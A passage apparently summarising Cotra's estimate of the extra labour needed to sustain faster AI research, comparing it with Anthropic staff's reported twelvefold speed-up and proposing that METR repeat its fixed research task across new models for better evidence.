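3. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

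Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. This agreement is weak support, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The second step also depends heavily on its assumption about how much labour matters relative to computing power for experiments. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, doubling or tripling the rate of improvement would need only about three to five times as much labour.

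METR's fixed research task could provide better evidence than staff estimates. If METR repeated the task with each new model and added a wider range of tasks, including some that need human judges, it could compare the hours people save with the rise in the models' scores.
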